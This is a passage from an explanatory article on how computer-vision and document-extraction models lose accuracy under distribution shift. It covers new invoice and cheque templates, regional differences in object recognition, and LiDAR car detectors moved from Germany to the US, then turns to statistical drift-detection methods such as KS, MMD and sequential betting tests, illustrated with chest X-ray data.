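LayoutLMv3's 18-point drop combines two effects, because it had less training data and that data was less similar to the test data. Another model, LMDX, scored 91.5% after training on 100 randomly chosen receipts, so 100 can be enough for a good score. But without a result for LayoutLMv3 on 100 random receipts, nobody can tell how much of its drop came from the unfamiliar formats.

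In a second test, the researchers trained LayoutLMv3 on CORD and asked it for the total on receipts from a different collection, SROIE. It scored 33.4%, compared with 95.4% for Claude. Claude's score is the better comparison because it shows that the SROIE totals were readable and that examples from CORD were enough to explain the task. LayoutLMv3's 97% on CORD is less comparable because it covers all the fields in that dataset, not only the total.

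The researchers' own method, BLOCKIE, divides a receipt into small blocks that make sense on their own, such as "Total sale" and its amount. A language model interprets each block with the help of similar blocks from other documents, then combines the results. The idea is that receipts with different layouts may still have similar blocks. With Claude, BLOCKIE raised the scores in the two tests to 94.5% and 97.1%. With the smaller Qwen 2.5 32B, it scored 86.5% and 91.0%, lower than Claude scored without BLOCKIE.

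### One date on 400 cheques

General-purpose models can also become dependent on a template if a company fine-tunes them on narrow data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on 2,998 synthetic American cheques to extract the payee, amount, date and bank, then tested the models on 750 more cheques with different records and backgrounds. This split was stricter than a random split by page, but the same program generated both sets.

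The researchers then tested four of the fine-tuned models on 400 Indian-style cheques from a public dataset. These cheques were from different banks, and their dates put the day before the month.

| Model | American cheques, before fine-tuning | American cheques, after fine-tuning | Indian-style cheques, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.7 | 98.3 | 59.3 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 50.4 | 90.6 | 78.8 |
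| SmolVLM-500M | 0.0 | 85.4 | 0.1 |
| SmolVLM2-256M | 0.0 | 72.6 | 0.0 |

*Scores are $F_1$, out of 100.*

Qwen had the highest score of the four models on American cheques but lost 39 points on the new ones. It gave the date as 06/05/2024 for all 400. Patel and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every cheque was from 2024, so the model never had to read the year. That explains the year better than the identical day and month. If the four fields count equally, wrong dates account for at most 25 of the 39 points, so the model must have done worse on other fields too.

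SmolVLM2-2.2B kept 87% of its score. Fine-tuning had made the two smallest models usable on American cheques, but that ability did not carry over at all. After separate fine-tuning on insurance forms with 36 fields, SmolVLM2-2.2B got only 29% of the fields right on forms of the same kind, while Qwen got 93%, so it would be a mistake to choose SmolVLM2-2.2B as the most dependable model in general.

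### Do general-purpose models solve the problem?

General-purpose models seem to do better in the invoice and receipt experiments, and Gómez and Sánchez conclude that these models learn the extraction task itself instead of memorising templates. The cheque results do not contradict this, because the models were adapted differently. Gemini and Claude received worked examples in the prompt, which left their weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the cheque models, and nothing in the training cheques penalised a model for relying on features that all those cheques shared.

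None of these experiments compared worked examples with fine-tuning in the same model on unfamiliar templates. Patel and colleagues did not test the untuned Qwen on the Indian-style cheques, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made it worse there or whether it would have struggled anyway. They also left the commercial models and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B out of that test. The contrast between worked examples and fine-tuning is a plausible explanation, but other differences could matter too. The models that held up best were generally much larger, and the Indian-style cheques changed the date format and the banks as well as the layout.

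In the electricity result, the gap between 67% and 95% may partly reflect how hard the templates were, because the older method and the language models were tested on different new templates. Without examples, Gemini's precision was only 81% and Mistral-small's 77%. The invoices were clean synthetic files that the researchers had converted to text, so the test did not measure how well the models read creased or badly scanned pages. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

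General-purpose models also make mistakes because they know too little about a template. On the American cheques, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned almost every correct date but also 686 wrong ones, because it listed anything on the cheque that looked like a date. Its $F_1$ for dates was 46.8, compared with 95.7 for the fine-tuned Qwen. According to Patel and colleagues, Qwen did better because it had learned to copy from the one region that contains the date. Fine-tuning may therefore also have made Qwen fragile on another kind of cheque.

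Companies have good reasons to fine-tune despite this risk. On the insurance forms, the fine-tuned Qwen models beat GPT-4.1, which was given no examples, by about 16 points, mainly because GPT-4.1 did badly on checkboxes. On RVL-CDIP, the best general-purpose model in the audit scored 72.1% without training on the benchmark, compared with 94.8% for the fine-tuned LayoutLMv3. Some of that gap comes from the benchmark's odd categories, in which cheques often count as budgets, but a company's own categories may be just as odd.

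### Giving the model a map of the page

El Hachem and colleagues tried to make a small vision-language model less dependent on familiar layouts. Their model, granite-docling-258M, converts a page image into structured text. It must first locate a region and classify it, for example as a heading or a table, and then read its contents. If the first step fails, the model may skip the region or repeat the same text endlessly.

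The researchers used a separate detector for the first step. It marks regions on the page and lists their types and coordinates. The model receives this list in its prompt with the full page image. Some other systems cut the page into the detected regions and lose anything the detector misses, but here the full image still includes it.

They tested the model with and without the map on about 10,000 pages whose structures had not appeared in its training data.

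| | $F_1$, familiar pages | $F_1$, unfamiliar pages | Precision, unfamiliar pages | Recall, unfamiliar pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without map | 84 | 37 | 94 | 26 |
| With map | 85 | 92 | 95 | 90 |

On unfamiliar pages, most of what the original model wrote was right, but it left out about three quarters of the content. The map fixed most of these omissions but barely changed the score on familiar pages, so a test on familiar pages alone would have shown almost none of the benefit. The map added about 15% to the processing time.

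The size of the gain may not carry over to other systems. The model is tiny by current standards, the test pages are not public, and the version with the map also had extra training. The detector had trained on a broad mix of documents, so it may have seen layouts new to the main model. Randomly removing some of the detected regions did no harm, but that test covered only familiar kinds of pages. On Chinese documents, which made up about 1% of the training data, the map raised the table score from 1 to 36 out of 100, still too low for a company to rely on.

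## How much accuracy is lost when a model moves to another region or population?

A model that recognises household objects can fail in a new country even if people there use the same phones, file formats and software. Kitchens, houses and wild animals differ from place to place, and so does the meaning of a word such as "stove". Measured losses range from a few percentage points for clear photographs of common objects to more than 70 points for a car detector trained in Germany and tested in the United States.

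### What changes with place

The same kind of object can look different from one region to another. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, collected photographs of stoves from six world regions, and the stoves with one or two burners came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. An object's surroundings can also differ. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toothbrushes, which people without a bathroom keep elsewhere. Some classes are also more common in one place than in another, and labels can have a local meaning. The same paper mentions photographs labelled "refrigerator" that show pots and pans a poorer household uses to keep things cool.

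| What changes | Type of shift | What unlabelled local images can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | Covariate | Help only if the training data contain similar objects |
| Surroundings | Covariate | Help only if the training data contain similar scenes |
| Frequency of each class | Label | Reveal the new frequencies, if each class looks the same |
| Meaning of a label | Concept | Nothing; someone has to ask local people |

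If the training set contains a few one-burner stoves, a developer can compare it with unlabelled local photographs and give those few examples more weight. If it contains none, someone has to label local examples. The operator can use the model's predictions to estimate how the frequency of each object has changed, but only under pure label shift, where the objects look the same as in training. If the model misses half the local stoves because they look unfamiliar, the estimated number of stoves will also be too low.

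### Soap, stoves and fences

In February 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial recognition services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one model trained on public data. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's monthly income. Human annotators marked a system's answer correct if any of its five best guesses matched the label.

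All six systems were less accurate for poorer households, with accuracy about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Every system labelled one photograph of soap from Nepal as food, and Microsoft's labels included cheese and bread. For soap in a British home, several systems returned bathroom fittings such as a sink, and IBM's returned "soap dispenser". The British photograph's setting seems to have provided a clue that was missing from the Nepalese one.

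The training data probably explains part of this loss. DeVries and colleagues mapped where the images in three popular collections came from and found far too few from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia relative to their populations. Developers had also usually found the images by searching for English words, and the same search in Hindi returns visibly different pictures.

The GeoDE collection allows a more controlled comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object and collected 61,940 images, with roughly equal numbers from each region. They asked for good light, no blur and a single unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the picture. They then tested CLIP and a simpler classifier whose final layer they had trained on ImageNet photographs.

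| Accuracy (%) | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.8 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet classifier | 69.9 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 |

The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa is about seven points for both models, but regional gaps are much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of European fences but only 60% of African ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. It often mistook Asian houses for religious buildings.

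For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the 95% range expected if region made no difference. With six regions per object, chance alone could produce roughly ten such cases. Even with a wider 99.9% range, 21 objects had at least one region outside it, which chance can't plausibly explain.

### Did better models close the gap?

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models, from older convolutional networks to large versions of CLIP. For each extra percentage point on ImageNet, accuracy rose by an average of 1.44 points on three standard robustness tests, which include sketches and objects in odd poses. On Dollar Street it rose by only 0.53 points.

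Better models improved on household photographs, but on Dollar Street they improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, though this overstates the trend because a model that fails nearly everywhere can't have a large gap. The gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and regions improved at similar rates. The evidence that progress widens the gap therefore comes mainly from Dollar Street, but neither dataset suggests that progress on standard benchmarks closes it.

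Adding representative images worked better. Richards and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street. Its regional gap there fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points, and its average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%. Geography probably doesn't explain all of that rise, because retraining also taught the network how Dollar Street uses its labels, while the original had to answer in ImageNet's categories. The result on GeoDE is more convincing because the retraining used none of its images. The gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0%.

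All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to estimate the regional gap in the multimodal models of 2026, which were trained on different data and can take instructions about what a label means.

### Place, income, photograph or label?

A regional gap may have causes other than geography, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Income is the hardest to separate because regions in the Dollar Street dataset also differ in wealth, so comparing Europe with Africa partly compares richer homes with poorer ones. DeVries and colleagues found signs that income has its own effect on accuracy. A fairer test would compare households with similar incomes in different countries.

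The photographs could also differ across regions. Objects are harder to recognize in any country when they are small, partly hidden or at an odd angle. Richards and colleagues argue that image quality is consistent across regions in both collections, but equally sharp photographs can still frame an object differently. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of each class and noted how they differed, for example in pose, size or style. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a model fails because the object is unusual or because the photographer stood far away.

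Ramaswamy and colleagues found direct evidence that the way people collect images affects accuracy. When they replaced about three quarters of the ImageNet training images with GeoDE images, average accuracy on GeoDE rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 to 3.3 percentage points. On Dollar Street, another dataset, accuracy rose only from 60% to 69%, and it fell for stoves and dustbins. In another test, adding GeoDE images from one region at a time improved accuracy both in that region and, by a smaller amount, in Europe. Some of the benefit therefore came from learning what GeoDE photographs look like in general, and some from learning local objects.

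Labels cause a different problem, because a model can describe an object correctly and still be marked wrong. In Dollar Street, a photograph of a straw mat may have the label "bed". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds two further descriptions to such images, one for the function ("object used for sleeping") and one for the object itself ("straw mat"). Whether "mat" is an error depends on the product. An app that describes a room to a blind user should probably say "mat", while a survey of sleeping arrangements needs "bed". GeoDE's organisers had the same difficulty and received too few photographs of stoves until they explained that any cooking surface counted. All the annotators in the 2019 study lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues thought this had very little effect.

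The best CLIP model's accuracy gap was 17.0 points on Dollar Street but 6.5 on GeoDE. The smaller figure is a better estimate of how place affects accuracy on common objects, because GeoDE has stricter photo requirements and clearer definitions. But it may be too low for the poorest households, because GeoDE's contributors were workers who uploaded pictures through a phone app.

### How an average hides a failing region

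As with new invoice templates, a model can have high average accuracy but do poorly on a small share of the images. If a model is 95% accurate in a region that supplies nine tenths of a company's images and 60% accurate in the region that supplies the rest, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Among 10,000 images, it makes 450 errors on those from the first region and 400 on those from the second, so almost half the errors come from a tenth of the images.

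Average accuracy can rise while accuracy in the small region falls. If an update raises accuracy to 97% in the large region and lowers it to 50% in the small one, overall accuracy rises to 92.3%, and the company would probably release the update.

Reporting the worst region's accuracy solves this problem, but the estimate is imprecise when that region has few test images. If a model gets 12 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 39% to 78%. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls worst-location accuracy "extremely brittle" on a wildlife benchmark for this reason, and also reports an average over locations with at least 50 images. That average is steadier, but it leaves out the locations with the least data.

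### Satellite images and camera traps

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, includes a test called FMoW, in which a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the later test images from 2016 to 2018. A standard network correctly classified only 32.3% of test images in its worst region.

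That figure alone doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost because of the shift, since the region's images might be hard for any model. *WILDS* gives the example of a program that counts heads of wheat. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, so the heads overlap and are harder to tell apart even for a program trained there. A fair comparison keeps the test images the same and changes only the training images. In this comparison for wheat, accuracy was 49.6% without training images from the test countries and 63.3% with some. For FMoW, including images from the later years in training raised worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%.

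The 16.3-point difference mostly reflects the passage of time, measured in the region where the model is weakest. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses on a new continent, because FMoW's training images already come from every region. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the Line*, the weakest region was generally Africa, which has the second-fewest training images. Oceania has the fewest, so a shortage of images can't fully explain Africa's lower accuracy.

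An average for Africa could hide a country where the model fails, just as a global average hides lower accuracy in Africa. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares the 25 countries or regions with the most FMoW training images instead of continents, because conditions vary so much within a continent. It uses only images from 2016 and 2017 to keep the effect of time small.

The second test, iWildCam, uses photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal sets off a motion or heat sensor. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports about 130,000 training photographs from 243 cameras and test photographs from 48 others, with 182 species in total. The score, macro $F_1$, averages the $F_1$ for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. It was 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from the other cameras.

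A camera trap stays in one spot, so its pictures share the same trees, angle and light, and often the same few species. A model can learn to associate an animal with a particular clearing. *WILDS* gives this as a likely cause of the accuracy loss and notes that using software to locate the animal first typically improves classification at camera traps. The two scores come from different photographs, but the researchers assigned cameras to training and testing at random, so neither group should be systematically harder.

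Both losses are large partly because the benchmark's creators chose datasets on which standard models did badly. They left out other real shifts that caused little harm, so 16 points is not a typical loss for a new location.

### German cars and American cars

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest explanation of why a model loses accuracy in a new region. It studies detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car, using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, rather than photographs. The German data, KITTI, come from around Karlsruhe. The main American comparison uses data that the self-driving company Waymo recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View.

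A detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3 out of 100 in the same cities on the easiest cases, nearby cars in plain view, while one trained on German data scored 11.9. Detectors moved to a new region still found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box (the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover) was above 0.7. When Wang and colleagues lowered that threshold below 0.4 on the German data, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained there.

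The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, and in Germany a compact car of about 4 metres. Suppose a detector draws a box 4 metres long inside the true 5-metre box, and also makes it 10% too narrow and 10% too low. The overlap is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$$

and the detection counts as a failure. Seen from above, height no longer matters, so the overlap is 0.72 and the same detection passes. This helps explain why the German-trained detector scored 45.2 when the researchers compared the boxes only from above.

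| Three-dimensional score, easiest cases | KITTI detector on Waymo data | Waymo detector on KITTI data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Average size difference added to each box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Further training with resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Further training on 10 local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| True box sizes filled in | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Detector trained on local data | 85.3 | 82.5 |

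Replacing the detector's predicted sizes with the true ones recovered most of the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that size was the main problem. Operators can't use this fix because they don't know the true sizes. The average size is much easier to find, for example in vehicle registrations or sales figures. Wang and colleagues used it to stretch or shrink the cars in the original training scenes, then trained the detector further on the result. This required no labelled scenes from the new country. Adding the difference in average size directly to the detector's predicted sizes worked badly because the detector had already adjusted its boxes a little to the new cars, so the correction went too far.

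The sensor usually sees only one side of a car, and the detector has to infer the rest from its training data. In that respect the shift resembles label shift, because the frequencies of the possible answers have changed and knowing the new average helps. Wang and colleagues point out that the same reasoning should apply to camera-based detectors, although they did not test any.

The datasets differed in more than country. KITTI used one laser scanner and Waymo five, and KITTI's scenes are all from clear days. The German-trained detector did far better on data from Palo Alto, where it scored 51.8 against 87.3 for the detector trained there. The Palo Alto detector scored 64.7 on Waymo's data, about 21 points below the detector trained on that data, so some of the loss occurs even between datasets from the United States.

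### From a laboratory to a warehouse

Even two buildings run by the same company can differ enough to reduce a model's accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, describe an experiment at Amazon with lifts that carry goods between floors on metal forks. A detector finds the parts of each fork, and a simple program then checks their spacing for signs of damage. The researchers trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images and applied them in a working warehouse without further training.

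| Detector | Laboratory score (mAP) | Accuracy at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |

The laboratory scores are within 1.2 points of one another and did not predict the differences in the warehouse. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the laboratory scores measure how well a detector finds the parts, while the warehouse figures measure the final verdict on each fork. But with RTMDet, the system raised a false alarm on almost 97% of the 1,089 warehouse images, which would make it useless.

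Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's success to its Transformer-based design, which research has found to be more robust than convolutional networks. Three detectors at one site are too few to establish that the design was the reason. The site also differed from the laboratory in several ways at once. One lift was too high for the laboratory's floor-mounted camera, and the new camera position put two forks in each picture.

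The 93.4% is also weak evidence of safety. For every detector, accuracy and the false-alarm rate add up to 100%, which suggests that none of the forks in the test was damaged. If so, a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 100%, and the experiment measured how often the system raised false alarms but not whether it would notice a broken fork.

To reduce false alarms, Liu and colleagues propose flagging a fork only after two alarms, which they calculate could in theory raise accuracy to 100%. But the Grounding DINO system produced about four false alarms for every 54 pictures of a fork, so most healthy forks would eventually be flagged unless the two alarms had to occur close together. At a second warehouse, wiring blocked the camera position, and a fisheye lens mounted elsewhere could not capture all the parts of the fork.

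## How can drift be detected without labels?

The accuracy figures for new regions and warehouses all came from labelled images. The operator of a deployed system rarely has labels for new images, or gets them months later, as when doctors find a cancer at a woman's next screening. But the operator can still compare the new images and the model's answers with older ones. This can reveal drift, although it doesn't show whether the model is making more mistakes.

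### The monitoring loop

Most monitors repeat the same steps:

1. Keep a reference sample of images from a period when the system worked well.
2. Reduce each image to a few numbers.
3. Collect a batch of new images, called a window, and reduce them in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.
5. Raise an alarm if chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

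Standard drift tests lose much of their power when they compare all the pixel values of an image at once, so it helps to reduce each image to fewer numbers first. Basic statistics such as brightness, contrast and sharpness take little computation and are easy to interpret, but a new invoice layout may leave them unchanged. An encoder can supply a few hundred learned features, which also reflect what the picture shows. The operator can also monitor the model's outputs, such as its probability for each class, which requires no extra network.

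If the reference sample stays fixed, ordinary seasonal changes, such as more pneumonia in winter, can raise an alarm every year. If it moves forward in time, it adapts to the seasons but also to the drift. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes this problem for tests that keep adding new data to the reference, because data added after a change make later observations look less unusual. Such a monitor might never detect a lens that wears slowly.

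### Three ways to compare old and new images

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per image, such as a cancer score. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $z$, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ the same share for the new scores. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_z \left|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

If 62% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3 but only 38% of the new ones are, $D$ is at least 0.24.

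The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images' features are. A common choice is $k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For $m$ reference images $x_i$ and $n$ new images $x'_j$,

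$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two sets of images, such as training images and recent production images. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If all three averages are 0.60, the result is 0. If only the average between the sets drops to 0.55, the result is 0.10. To judge whether 0.10 is unusual, software shuffles the images between the two sets hundreds of times and recalculates the result each time. The difference is significant at the 5% level if no more than about 5% of the shuffles produce a value at least as large.

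MMD can detect a change in how features combine, which separate KS tests on each feature would miss. For example, a camera's images might have the same distributions of brightness and contrast as before, but the bright images now have low contrast.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The operator labels the reference images "old" and the window "new", trains on half of each set and tests on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 55% on 200 test images is weak evidence of drift, since guessing would score 55% or higher about 9% of the time. On 1,000 test images, guessing would score that high less than 0.1% of the time. The classifier can also rank the images by how "new" they look, so a person can inspect those ranked highest.

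### How many images a test needs

For a KS test at the 5% level with $n$ reference scores and $m$ new scores, the critical distance is approximately

$$D_{\text{crit}} = 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Suppose the reference sample contains 10,000 normally distributed scores. If drift raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations, the true distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.040. For the shift of 0.6 standard deviations in the earlier mammography example, it is 0.236.

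| New images in the window | Critical distance | Chance of an alarm, shift of 0.1 | Chance of an alarm, shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.137 | about 12% | at least 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | about 70% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 1,000 new images, the test detects the small shift about 70% of the time, even though the shift's true distance of 0.040 is below the critical distance of 0.045. This is because the test uses the largest gap in the sample, which random variation tends to widen. With 100 images the test usually misses the shift, and with 10,000 it almost always detects it.

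A detected shift is not necessarily harmful. At the threshold in the mammography example, a rise in scores of 0.1 standard deviations increases the share of healthy women flagged from 5.0% to 6.1%. If nearly all of a model's scores are far from its threshold, the same rise may change almost no decisions. The KS test gives the same result in both cases, and with a large enough window it will detect even a trivial difference.

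Mixing images from different sources can hide a large shift in one of them. Suppose a clinic has five X-ray machines and only one gets new software, which raises its scores by 0.6 standard deviations. Pooling equal numbers of images from each machine reduces the distance between the old and new score distributions from 0.236 to 0.047, a difference that a test on 100 images will usually miss. A separate test for the upgraded machine would almost certainly detect the shift with 100 images. In Grampian, one machine imaged 100 women in about ten days.

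Changes in a rare class are harder to detect. If the number of women with cancer doubles from 80 to 160 in 10,000, the distribution of scores changes by 0.008 at most, well below the critical distance even for a window of 10,000. A monitor that tracks the scores of all women would probably miss the doubling.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If an operator tests ten independent features this way, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature must be significant at the 0.5% level. For 1,000 new images, this raises the critical distance from 0.045 to 0.057, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

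Repeating a test every day also makes false alarms more likely. Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a monitor may run for years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes a similar limit for standard confidence intervals, which are valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand.

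*Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a common rolling test without correction raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of data streams that contained no drift. The data came from evaluations of language models, so the exact rates may not apply to images.

A fixed alarm limit can be even worse with small samples. The population stability index (PSI), a popular measure in credit scoring, compares two histograms, and users often treat any value above 0.2 as drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 0.4 days with 250. Unlike the critical KS distance, the limit of 0.2 doesn't rise for small samples. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms from other tests, but the reported counts are identical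 with and without it.

### Monitoring as a series of bets

Sequential tests are designed for an operator who checks the data continuously. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a version based on e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed, whatever happened before. The monitor multiplies them together as data arrive:

$$M_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_t$$

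A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that this product ever becomes large in the absence of drift:

$$P\left(M_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\text{ at any time } t\right) \leq \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the alarm goes off when the product reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every image for years.

The method works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever a new score is above the reference median, and by 0.8 whenever it is below. Without drift, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. If every score rises by 0.6 standard deviations, 73% of the new scores will be above the reference median. The stake then typically grows by about 7% per image and reaches 20 after about 42 images.

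A poor choice of bet size can delay or prevent detection. If scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations, only 54% of them are above the original median, and bets of 20% shrink the monitor's total in the long run. With smaller bets, using factors of 1.08 and 0.92, the total would reach 20 after about 950 images. The limit on false alarms is the same for both bet sizes.

This simple version bets only on higher scores, so it can't detect a fall. It also loses most of its stake during a long period without drift, so it responds more slowly to a later change. Starting new bets at regular intervals can help, but each new bet adds another chance of a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) therefore controls the average time until a false alarm instead. Its monitors also learn which way to bet as data arrive. On three real datasets, including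 one from software that helps doctors write notes, they detected shifts faster than fixed-direction monitors with the same false-alarm level.

A finite reference sample can also cause false alarms. As an extreme example, suppose it contains a single image and the next ten all score higher. The reference image probably had an unusually low score, so the chance that the eleventh new image also scores higher is 11 in 12, even without drift. A monitor that uses a 50% chance would treat this run as evidence of drift. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* calculates the correct probability from the earlier results, which keeps the guarantee valid with a fixed reference sample.

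### Early tests on small images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of these methods. It tested them on handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes. The table shows how often each method detected the shifts at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
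|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained encoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests with the Bonferroni correction detected drift about as well overall as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which surprised the researchers. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly on small windows, probably because training it uses up some of the images.

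Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, a test on the model's class probabilities detected the largest rotations, movements and zooms every time, but the weakest noise only 10% of the time. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the test detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. An operator who expects only a few odd images may do better to look for them individually.

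Rabanser and colleagues also gave an example of a clear but harmless shift. A model learned to recognise objects photographed from angles in one half of a circle and then received pictures taken from the other half. The tests detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, where people had drawn the sixes slightly differently.

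The images in these experiments were at most 32 pixels wide, and the researchers created most of the shifts in software, so the detection rates are a poor guide to current medical or industrial systems. Detecting drift in larger images still requires a large enough window of inputs.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. It used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, and a model for detecting 14 findings. The disease changed the appearance of many patients' lungs on X-rays, while public health rules reduced visits for other illnesses.

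For each comparison, the researchers drew 500 images from an older period and 500 from a newer one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They applied MMD to 512 image features combined with the model's 14 outputs. The test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed nearly the same. Because the researchers did not correct for repeated tests, some alarms could have been due to chance.

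They then changed the mix of patients artificially, usually with 4,000 images in each set. The monitor raised an alarm when they added 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but patients aged 65 or over had to increase by 30%. The rarity of younger patients does not fully explain the difference, because the monitor also detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were more common. A hospital could therefore notice a change in one group of patients much later than a change in another.

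Window size mattered here too. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with a window of 4,000 images, but with 500 it did not detect any increase up to 50%. The study's dataset contains about 4,000 images a month from a group of three hospitals, so filling the larger window would take the group about a month. A small clinic might need much longer.

Changes of equipment may be easier to detect. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) tested a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its drift monitor, which combined a classifier with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected a sudden switch to another manufacturer's machine ($P < 0.001$) and found no significant difference when there was no switch ($P = 0.41$).

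### Features or outputs?

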